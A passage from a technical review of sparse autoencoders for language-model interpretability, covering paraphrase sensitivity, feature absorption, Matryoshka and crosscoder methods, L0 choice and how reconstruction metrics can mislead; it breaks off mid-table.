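Gao and colleagues also changed k after training. Using slightly more latents than in training continued to lower the MSE. Using many more raised it substantially and had a milder effect on downstream loss, even though more latents should allow a better reconstruction. This probably happens because training never corrects a latent's score on tokens where it isn't among the top k, so switching it on there adds an untrained amount to the reconstruction.

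Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains one SAE on two budgets at once, for example with the loss

L(k) + L(4k)/8

With k = 32, the latents ranked 33rd to 128th are also trained to contribute to reconstruction, though with less weight. Training them this way kept reconstruction improving as more latents were allowed to be active, but slightly increased the error at k itself. A fixed threshold could also replace TopK after training without making reconstruction worse.

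In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) averaged the training loss over every sparsity budget k up to a maximum. On Gemma 2 2B, one SAE trained this way with a maximum of 128 matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs that they trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. When they lowered k on an ordinary TopK SAE after training, many latents that had been active at k = 128 were then active less than once in 100,000 tokens. A researcher who lowers k to get shorter explanations therefore loses part of the dictionary.

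Another option is to penalise the scores of latents that TopK does not select. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) does this in SAEs for image models, adding an L1 penalty on the latents not selected for the current image. It exempts latents that are not selected anywhere in the batch, because the penalty would push them towards becoming dead with nothing to oppose it. The penalty left reconstruction almost unchanged. It also raised the paper's monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's most strongly activating images are to one another, in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k.

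In the same experiments, larger values of k improved reconstruction but made latents less specific. For one image model without the added penalty, the average monosemanticity score on ImageNet fell from 0.35 at k = 32 to 0.24 at k = 64 and 0.16 at k = 128.

### Does a latent stay active under a paraphrase?

An alarm based on one latent should detect dangerous content however it is worded. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that normally activate it. They had a language model write ten new texts for each latent, based on examples that activated it, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 latents with meanings clear enough to get an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts.

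Flaws in the new texts probably don't explain why the latent failed to activate. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of those that didn't activate the latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of texts that did.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that, if it is active on a text, it is also active on a paraphrase of that text. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. For each text, they averaged the activations over all tokens and ran the SAE on the average. The averaging is a weakness because the SAEs were trained mainly on single tokens, and because it can dilute a feature that is present on only one word.

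To separate the effect of the budget from that of dictionary size, they trained three SAEs for each combination of three budgets and three dictionary sizes. They call a latent rare if it is active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. The table averages over the three dictionary sizes. Its last column gives the share of examples in which the lowest selected score and the highest rejected score differ by less than 0.01.

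| Active budget k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Near-ties at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Width had little effect on sensitivity. Averaged over the three budgets, it was 0.575 with 3,072 latents, 0.589 with 6,144 and 0.570 with 12,288. At the largest width, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the MSE from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone choosing k by reconstruction error would therefore pick the budget at which rare latents are least reliable on average. Common latents, active on at least half of activations, kept a sensitivity above 0.95 in both the smallest and the largest SAEs.

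However, these figures are not fully consistent. In the main comparison of repairs, the widest SAE has a sensitivity of 0.585 at k = 128. Its average sensitivity over all three budgets is 0.570, so its average over the two smaller budgets would have to be about 0.56, which would mean that sensitivity does not decline as k increases at that width. An appendix gives 0.454 for the same configuration, which is consistent with a decline. The effect of k is therefore less certain for the widest SAE than it appears from the overall averages.

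### The active margin

Huang and colleagues explain the losses by the active margin, which is how far a latent's score lies above the highest rejected score. Rewording a text shifts all the scores a little. If a latent scores 1.02 and the best rejected latent scores 1.00, a small shift can reverse their order, even if the feature is still present. To test this, they sorted selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. Four of the groups are shown here, for k = 128:

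| Margin on the original text | Dropped out on the paraphrase | Average rank, original | Average rank, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.56 to 0.88 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

The highest rates probably overstate the problem. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every selected latent. At this budget the lowest selected scores are often negative, and a ReLU then sets them to zero, so some of these latents were never active. The link between a small margin and dropping out is also weaker in a separate statistic. When Huang and colleagues compared a latent that dropped out with one that stayed active, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time, whereas the rates for the eight groups would imply about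 90%.

Latents that barely pass the cutoff for activation are also a problem in other designs. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, 61.8% of the active latents closest to their thresholds became inactive when the input was paraphrased, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away.

Raising k lets in lower-ranked latents, which tend to have thin margins. Average sensitivity can therefore fall even if the latents already active at k = 32 are as stable as before. Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising slightly as L0 increased. This may be because they based their new texts mainly on each latent's strongest activations, and a larger budget makes it easier for a strongly active latent to stay active. They also found that sensitivity fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Huang and colleagues tested much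 narrower SAEs.

Neither study covers the rarest latents, which matter most for detecting unusual dangers. Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. Huang and colleagues left out those active on less than 0.5% of activations, a cutoff that excluded about three quarters of the live latents in their widest SAE at k = 128.

Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. One paraphrase changes "Former secretary of state" to "ex-secretary of state", so a latent for the word "former" should switch off, but a latent for political office should stay active. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may properly track wording, and they leave open whether the latents that dropped out represented concepts people would recognise.

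### Repairing the order at the cutoff

Huang and colleagues found that training the SAE to leave a wider gap between selected and rejected scores halved the share of near-ties. But it also quadrupled the MSE and reduced the sensitivity of rare latents by 15.6 points.

Their own method, pairwise rank stabilisation, acts only on latents that are active on the original text. It adds a penalty if such a latent's score on the paraphrase is not at least 0.01 above a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. On 856 new texts not used to choose the method or its settings, this raised rare-latent sensitivity by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, while MSE rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The method changed which latents were selected, but the share of near-ties at the cutoff stayed at about 54%. It did little for other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of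 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the gain on GPT-2 may come from latents becoming active more often in general. In a separate check, the repair raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. Even before the repair, 45.2% is high for latents that are active on at most 5% of activations. This suggests that the averaged activations of different texts have a lot in common regardless of what the texts mean. If so, this measure of sensitivity partly reflects that overlap.

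## How can the demand for sparsity produce misleading features?

Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs largely remove shrinkage, but their training still favours any dictionary that describes activations with fewer active latents. Such a dictionary can differ from the model's own features even when the reconstruction is perfect.

### Merging

Suppose that two features have directions d₁ and d₂ at right angles and always occur together, each at strength 1. The activation is then x = d₁ + d₂, which has length √2. An SAE can represent it with two latents or one:

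| | Two latents | One merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | d₁ and d₂ | (d₁ + d₂)/√2 |
| Strengths | 1 and 1 | √2 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |

Merging lowers an L1 penalty by 0.59λ and a JumpReLU SAE's L0 penalty by λ. In a TopK SAE, it frees one of the k places for another latent.

If the two features always occur together, the activations contain no evidence that there are two. Merging does more harm when features vary independently, as colours and shapes do. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary of 100 latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example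 of a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because they have room for more combinations.

Composition is visible in the decoder directions. The directions for "red triangle" and "red square" both contain the direction for "red", so the cosine between them is 0.5, whereas separate directions for "red", "triangle" and "square" would be at right angles.

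### Absorption

A related problem arises when one feature implies another. For example, every "elephant" token starts with E. Suppose the general feature "starts with E" has direction d_E and the specific feature "elephant" has direction d_el. The two directions are at right angles, and both features have strength 1. With the correct dictionary, both latents are active on "elephant".

The SAE can lower L0 on "elephant" from 2 to 1 by giving the elephant latent the direction (d_E + d_el)/√2. At strength √2, this latent reconstructs the whole activation by itself, so the general latent can stay at zero. A one-step encoder can produce this pattern if the general latent's encoder row is d_E − d_el, which gives a reading of 1 on "eagle" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "elephant". The reconstruction is still perfect on both words.

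If 10% of tokens start with E and 1% are "elephant", the general latent is active on only 9% of tokens. Its recall, the share of tokens starting with E on which it is active, is 90%. Its precision is still 100%, because it is active only on tokens that start with E. Someone who reads the texts that activate it will see only words starting with E and will probably conclude that it detects all of them. Recall can fall further each time another E-word gets its own latent.

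Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem and proved that an L1 penalty encourages it. Let δ be the degree of absorption, so that on "elephant" the general latent has strength 1 − δ and the elephant latent supplies the rest of d_E. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ from 0 to 1, while the penalty falls steadily as δ rises. Their proof lets the elephant latent's decoder direction grow longer than one, which makes absorption look cheaper than it would be in a standard SAE. With the length fixed at one, the sum of strengths is

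1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This still falls as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for features of any strength. It also shows that TopK favours full absorption, which frees one of the k slots for active latents, over partial absorption, which keeps the general latent active and so frees no slot.

Small experiments by Chanin and colleagues confirm the mechanism. They trained an L1 SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. In another setup, one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside a general feature present on 25%. The latent for the general feature did not fire on that 5% of inputs, missing a fifth of that feature's occurrences. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger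 set of features.

Absorption was only partial when the general feature's strength varied:

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent always supplies the two features in the same proportion, and the general latent makes up the difference. An alarm that triggers when the general latent exceeds 0.5 would miss the last three cases. Absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, though the general latent then fell only to 0.67.

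### How common is absorption in language models?

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs using a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter. In a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to represent "starts with S". It does not activate on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, a latent for "short" activates, and its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. That is about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on this token as the main latent does when it is active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

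They then ablated latents to see which ones the model's answer depended on. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

They automate this test with a metric called the absorption rate. For each letter, they find the latents that best detect it, then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those latents activate. A token counts as absorption if one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a direction that overlaps with the probe's. The rate is the number of these tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

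Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and the L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the study. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed feature. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

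First letters are a convenient test case with little bearing on safety, and this report has no comparable measurement for features such as deception. But the same mechanism can operate wherever one feature implies another. A general "deception" latent could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception because that kind has its own latent. A monitor relying on the general latent would then consistently miss that kind.

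### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka loss, which Gemma Scope 2 uses to reduce absorption, adds up the errors of several nested SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues, who introduced it, used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

In the elephant example, suppose the "starts with E" latent is among the first 2,048 and the elephant latent is in the last group. Without absorption, each of the four smaller SAEs reconstructs d_E on "elephant" and misses only d_el, for a squared error of 1. With absorption, the "starts with E" latent does not fire, so each smaller SAE misses both features, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the total loss on every elephant token, which can outweigh the benefit of freeing a place in the budget.

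The nested loss doesn't protect two latents in the same group in this way, because every nested SAE contains either both or neither. Choosing the group sizes at random for each batch would address this, but Bussmann and colleagues got slightly better results on Gemma 2 2B with fixed sizes.

They compared the design with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of that model. Both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

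| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The directions in the Matryoshka dictionary also overlapped less, which suggests less composition. The Matryoshka SAE explained two points less variance, which amounts to about 7% more reconstruction error, and it took about 50% longer to train. Its downstream loss was comparable at higher values of L0, and its autointerp scores were similar to those of ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. Anyone choosing between these two SAEs by reconstruction error would pick the BatchTopK SAE, even though it had nearly ten times as much absorption.

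*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not ensure that the same useful features reappear in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

Jin and colleagues try to avoid the loss in reconstruction by changing how the penalty adds up strengths. For each latent, they square its strengths across a batch, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose a batch contains ten E-words, one of which is "elephant". The new penalty is √10 + √1 ≈ 4.16 for the correct pair of latents and √9 + √2 ≈ 4.41 for the absorbed pair, so it favors the correct pair. An L1 penalty favors the absorbed pair, because it is 11 for the correct pair and 10.41 for the absorbed one. The method applies mainly to latents with similar directions, so that it does not push unrelated features together. Jin and colleagues report less absorption with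 no loss of reconstruction quality. Their proof that the new penalty discourages absorption holds only when the degree of absorption exceeds a threshold, which is δ = 0.25 in this example. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition.

Another approach, used in *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), builds the hierarchy into the encoder by letting a specific latent be active only when its assigned general latent is active too. An elephant latent assigned to a "starts with E" latent therefore could not replace it. Finding the right pairs is difficult. Cao and colleagues show that checking which latents are active together is not enough. One latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever an unrelated latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. In an ordinary SAE, the same check would also miss complete absorption,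 because the general latent is inactive whenever the absorbing latent is active.

### An L0 that is too low

Absorption can occur at any sparsity level, but a small L0 causes an additional distortion. If an activation contains more features than the number of latents the SAE may use, the SAE has to leave some features out. The active latents can reduce the resulting error by mixing a little of the missing features into their own directions.

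*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives an example with two features at right angles and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each feature has strength 1 when present. With the correct directions, the SAE misses the second feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent's direction is turned towards the second feature, so that it contains the two in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, the error rises from 0 to 0.31 when the first feature is alone but falls from 1 to 0.08 when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.15.

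The SAE can do even better, with zero error, if the first latent keeps its correct direction and the second points halfway between the two features. This solution is absorption, since the second feature never occurs alone in this example.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, in a simplified SAE without offsets, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more than k features, so gradient descent would move away from it even if training started there. They tested this with five features, of which two were present on average. An SAE that started with the correct directions but had an L0 of 1.8 drifted away from them. The latents for four of the features gained a positive component of the fifth when it tended to occur with them, a negative component when it tended to occur without them, and none when it was independent of them.

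The proof accounts only for positive amounts of the missing feature, so it does not explain the negative components. A likely explanation is the decoder offset, which the proof leaves out. The offset can add a missing feature's average strength to every input, so the latents only need to correct for whether the feature is more or less likely than usual. A latent for French poetry might then contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which has no sensible interpretation. Steering with such a latent would change several features at once, and some of these changes may not correspond to anything the model normally represents.

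A larger experiment used 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50. At 18, many latents were correct but some mixed features together, and at 5 every latent was wrong to some degree. Yet the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower MSE than the true dictionary at the same L0 (2.73 versus 4.88). Papers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the true dictionary would look worse than an incorrect one when L0 is this low.

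The damage is also hard to undo. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and rose gradually to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features.

### Choosing L0

Nobody knows how many features are present in a language model's activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. They train SAEs at a range of L0 values and compute the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions in each SAE. If two latents for unrelated features each contain 0.3 of the same third feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.09. Mixing therefore raises the average, and in the 50-feature experiment the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

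On Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, the average was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. It rose sharply when L0 was too low. The latents were most useful for classifying text when L0 was just above the point where this rise began. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250 at this layer, whereas most public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

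They recommend the method mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, because the curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range. The method also requires training many SAEs. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. For an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, it was about 7.6 instead of 11.

There may be no single correct L0 even for one SAE. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope did best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, well below 200, although Chanin and colleagues warn against treating this as an optimum because it varied between letters. Raising L0 also has drawbacks. Huang and colleagues found that rare latents became less stable under paraphrase as more latents were allowed to be active. JumpReLU SAEs may work better than BatchTopK SAEs because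 each latent has its own threshold. On the artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's 2025 recipe settled near the true L0 for a wide range of λ.

### When L1 made two models look more different than they were

The distortions that affect a single SAE can also mislead a comparison of two models. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, helps researchers find what this training changed. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and computes one strength f_j for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_j^base for reconstructing the base model's activation and d_j^chat for reconstructing the chat model's.

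The directions can have any length. If d_j^base has a length near zero, the latent contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and researchers had taken such "chat-only" latents to be concepts that chat training introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce them even when both models represent the concept. For a crosscoder, the penalty is λ times the sum of

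f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The sparsity penalty causes two kinds of error. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it occurs. The penalty acts on each model's part separately, so with a squared-error loss the earlier one-feature formula applies to each part. With λ = 1, the chat part shrinks to 1.5 and the base part to zero. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model represents the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

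The other error is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the same concept in the two models. If a concept has strength 1 in both, one shared latent with two directions of length one incurs an L1 penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length one, incur the same total penalty. L1 therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because the separate latents count as two toward its limit on active latents, while the shared latent counts as one.

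Minder and colleagues detected these errors with a test called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they found the multiplier β that brings β f_j d_j^chat closest to the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. The base multiplier divided by the chat multiplier is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. In the complete-shrinkage example, this ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

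They also calculate the ratio separately for the reconstructions and for the reconstruction errors. After complete shrinkage, no latent reconstructs the concept for the base model, so it remains in the base model's error, whereas after decoupling, other latents reconstruct it and it appears in the base model's reconstruction. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

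An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed the test. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed, with error ratios close to zero. The L1 crosscoder had more chat-only latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but fewer of them reflected real differences between the models.

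A causal test supported this result. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of selected latents at their measured strengths, and ran the rest of the chat model from there. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. For both crosscoders, adding every latent's difference between the two models reduced this divergence by 78% near the start of responses, so the crosscoders captured the change in behaviour equally well.

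The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders differed in how well the lengths of their latents' directions identified the important latents. Minder and colleagues used these lengths to select the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that looked most chat-specific, then split them into higher- and lower-ranked halves. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-ranked half reduced the distance by 50% and the lower-ranked half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned useful chat-specific latents, but the lengths of their directions didn't identify them.

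Some BatchTopK latents represented false statements by the user and several kinds of harmful request, which are the sort of change a safety researcher would look for. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models, but they studied only the middle layers of small models. Neither crosscoder captured the whole change. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about its behaviour as the latents did. Even a truly chat-specific latent may not represent a new concept, because the method cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an existing one that the chat model uses in new situations.

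## Does a good reconstruction preserve what the model does?

As absorption shows, an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still have misleading latents. Researchers have several ways to check whether the model at least behaves the same when it runs on x̂ instead of x, but the same SAE can look nearly perfect on one measure and poor on another.

### Four measures and what they ignore

| Measure | Calculation | What it ignores |
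|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | MSE divided by the MSE of always predicting the average activation | Which parts of the activation the later layers use |
| Downstream loss | Loss with x̂ spliced in, minus the model's normal loss | Changes in the probabilities of tokens that did not come next |
| KL divergence | Σ P ln(P/Q), averaged over tokens, where P and Q are the next-token probabilities before and after splicing | Whether the later layers reached their prediction in the same way |
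| Loss recovered | Downstream loss rescaled so that deleting the activation scores 0% and leaving it alone scores 100% | How much damage remains in absolute terms |

Papers often report 1 − FVU instead, calling it "variance explained" or R². Losses and KL divergences are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a rise of about 0.7 nats means that p has halved.

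Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and splicing in the SAE changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is 0.69 in both cases, so the downstream loss is zero. The KL divergence is 0.42, because it covers all three tokens. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether the SAE preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, although like downstream loss it compares only outputs.

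### The baseline behind "loss recovered"

Loss recovered is

(L_deleted − L_spliced) / (L_deleted − L_clean)

A model might have a normal loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 with the SAE spliced in and to 13.0 when every activation at that layer is set to zero. The SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, so it scores 98%. Against a less destructive baseline with a loss of 4.0, such as one that keeps some of the layer's information, the same SAE recovers 0.8 of 1.0 points and scores 80%, although it still raises the loss by 0.2.

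A loss of 13.0 is worse than random guessing, because guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. On the first scale, an SAE that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 22%.

The baseline also makes scores hard to compare between parts of a model. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, while zeroing one MLP's output deletes only that MLP's contribution. This difference may partly explain why Rajamanoharan and colleagues' L1 SAEs for Gemma-7B scored about ten points higher on the residual stream than on MLP outputs.

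In the best-known example of a flattering score, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline that zeroes the activations. But the spliced model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They argue that compute is the more natural scale, because a high score against zeroing is weak evidence that an SAE explains the model's behaviour well.

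The compute scale can exaggerate the damage done by a reconstruction. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, but a model trained with a tenth of the compute has more than a tenth of the capability. The conversion also requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models, and outsiders often don't know this. The simplest remedy is to report the clean, spliced and baseline losses, so that readers can calculate whichever score they want.

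### Why equal errors do unequal harm

Let e = x̂ − x be the SAE's error on one token. When e is small, the KL divergence is approximately

½ eᵀHe

where H is a matrix that describes how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in each direction. MSE, as the first section noted, weighs every direction equally.

Suppose that x has 100 dimensions and that H is 10 along one of them and 0.1 along each of the rest. An error of length 0.2 adds 0.04 to the squared error whichever way it points. But it causes a KL divergence of 0.2 nats along the sensitive dimension, 0.002 along any other, and about 0.004 on average in a random direction, since most of a random error lies along dimensions that barely affect the output. So an SAE whose errors lie along the sensitive dimension causes about 50 times the KL divergence we would predict from its MSE if we assumed that its errors were random.

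Another weakness of FVU is that it depends on how much the activations vary. If one direction has a variance of 9 and all the others have a total variance of 1, an SAE that captures only the first leaves 10% unexplained. If that direction's variance rises to 99, the same SAE leaves only 1% unexplained, although it still misses everything else. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports a similar problem in the middle layers of language models. At a fixed sparsity, the way activation variance scales inflated R² as models grew, while the SAEs preserved behaviour less well.

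He et al. found that variance explained did not always reflect how well their SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B preserved the model's performance. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally lowered the downstream loss. The SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and then gradually better, even though variance explained was substantial at nearly every layer.

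MSE is still a useful guide within a single family of SAEs. Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents while keeping L0 fixed, and found that both KL divergence and downstream loss followed a power law in MSE, so each halving of MSE went with the same percentage fall in downstream loss. The quadratic formula gives a reason to expect something like this, because if a larger dictionary shrinks the errors without changing their distribution across directions, the harm falls with the squared error.

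The relation between MSE and downstream loss differs across SAE designs. On GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions at the same MSE. The relation also does not hold within a single SAE when k is raised far above its training value, as in Gao and colleagues' overfitting test. A low MSE also does not rule out uniform shrinkage.

### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

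In 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, tested whether SAE errors affect a model more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activations. On the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors accumulating over many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence when he replaced only one token's activation. On attention outputs the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

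Gurnee called these errors "pathological", but comparing them with random errors may have overstated how unusual they are. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, while a random error spreads evenly over all of them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation, and moved the original activation the same distance in that direction. These changes did far more harm than evenly spread ones, and generally about as much as the SAE's errors. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but it varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that moving an activation towards another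 real one affects the model more than moving it in a random direction.

This reply explains most of the puzzle, but it doesn't make the SAEs any more faithful. The reconstructions still change the model's predictions as much as Gurnee measured. The new baseline only shows that a shift of the same size towards a different, plausible activation would change them about as much. That is not very reassuring for someone relying on the reconstruction, because moving from one plausible activation to another changes what the activation represents.

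### What the errors contain

Gao and colleagues found that their scaling curves for MSE fit much better with a constant term, an amount of error that no increase in SAE size removes. This suggests that the unexplained part of an activation doesn't consist only of features that the dictionary was too small to hold, since a larger SAE would eventually capture those. They proposed that activations might contain unstructured noise or structure that suits SAEs badly.

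In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 activations, and fitted a linear map from each activation x to the SAE's error on it. The map predicted roughly half of the error, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% between SAEs. Shrinkage alone does not explain this, because the predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x, where pure shrinkage would give 1.

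The linearly predictable part probably contains features that the SAE has not learned. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, whereas the remaining, "nonlinear" part stayed about the same size in the middle layers when L0 was fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated tests of interpretability. These differences are modest but consistent with the scaling result.

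The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately, and each part restored the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. Replacing the encoder with a more accurate step-by-step solver cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

They also found that SAEs of different sizes fail on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. Training a larger SAE therefore lowers the average error but does little to change which tokens it reconstructs worst.

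### Training for the model's predictions

If some directions affect later layers more than others, an SAE could learn which ones from the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the squared error in the training loss with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. They kept the L1 penalty and froze the language model. They argued that an SAE trained on squared error uses part of its limited dictionary for patterns that have little effect on the model's predictions.

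On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the downstream loss of ordinary SAEs at the same L0. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6 with similar downstream loss.

| What the SAE learned to match | L0 | Live latents | Downstream loss |
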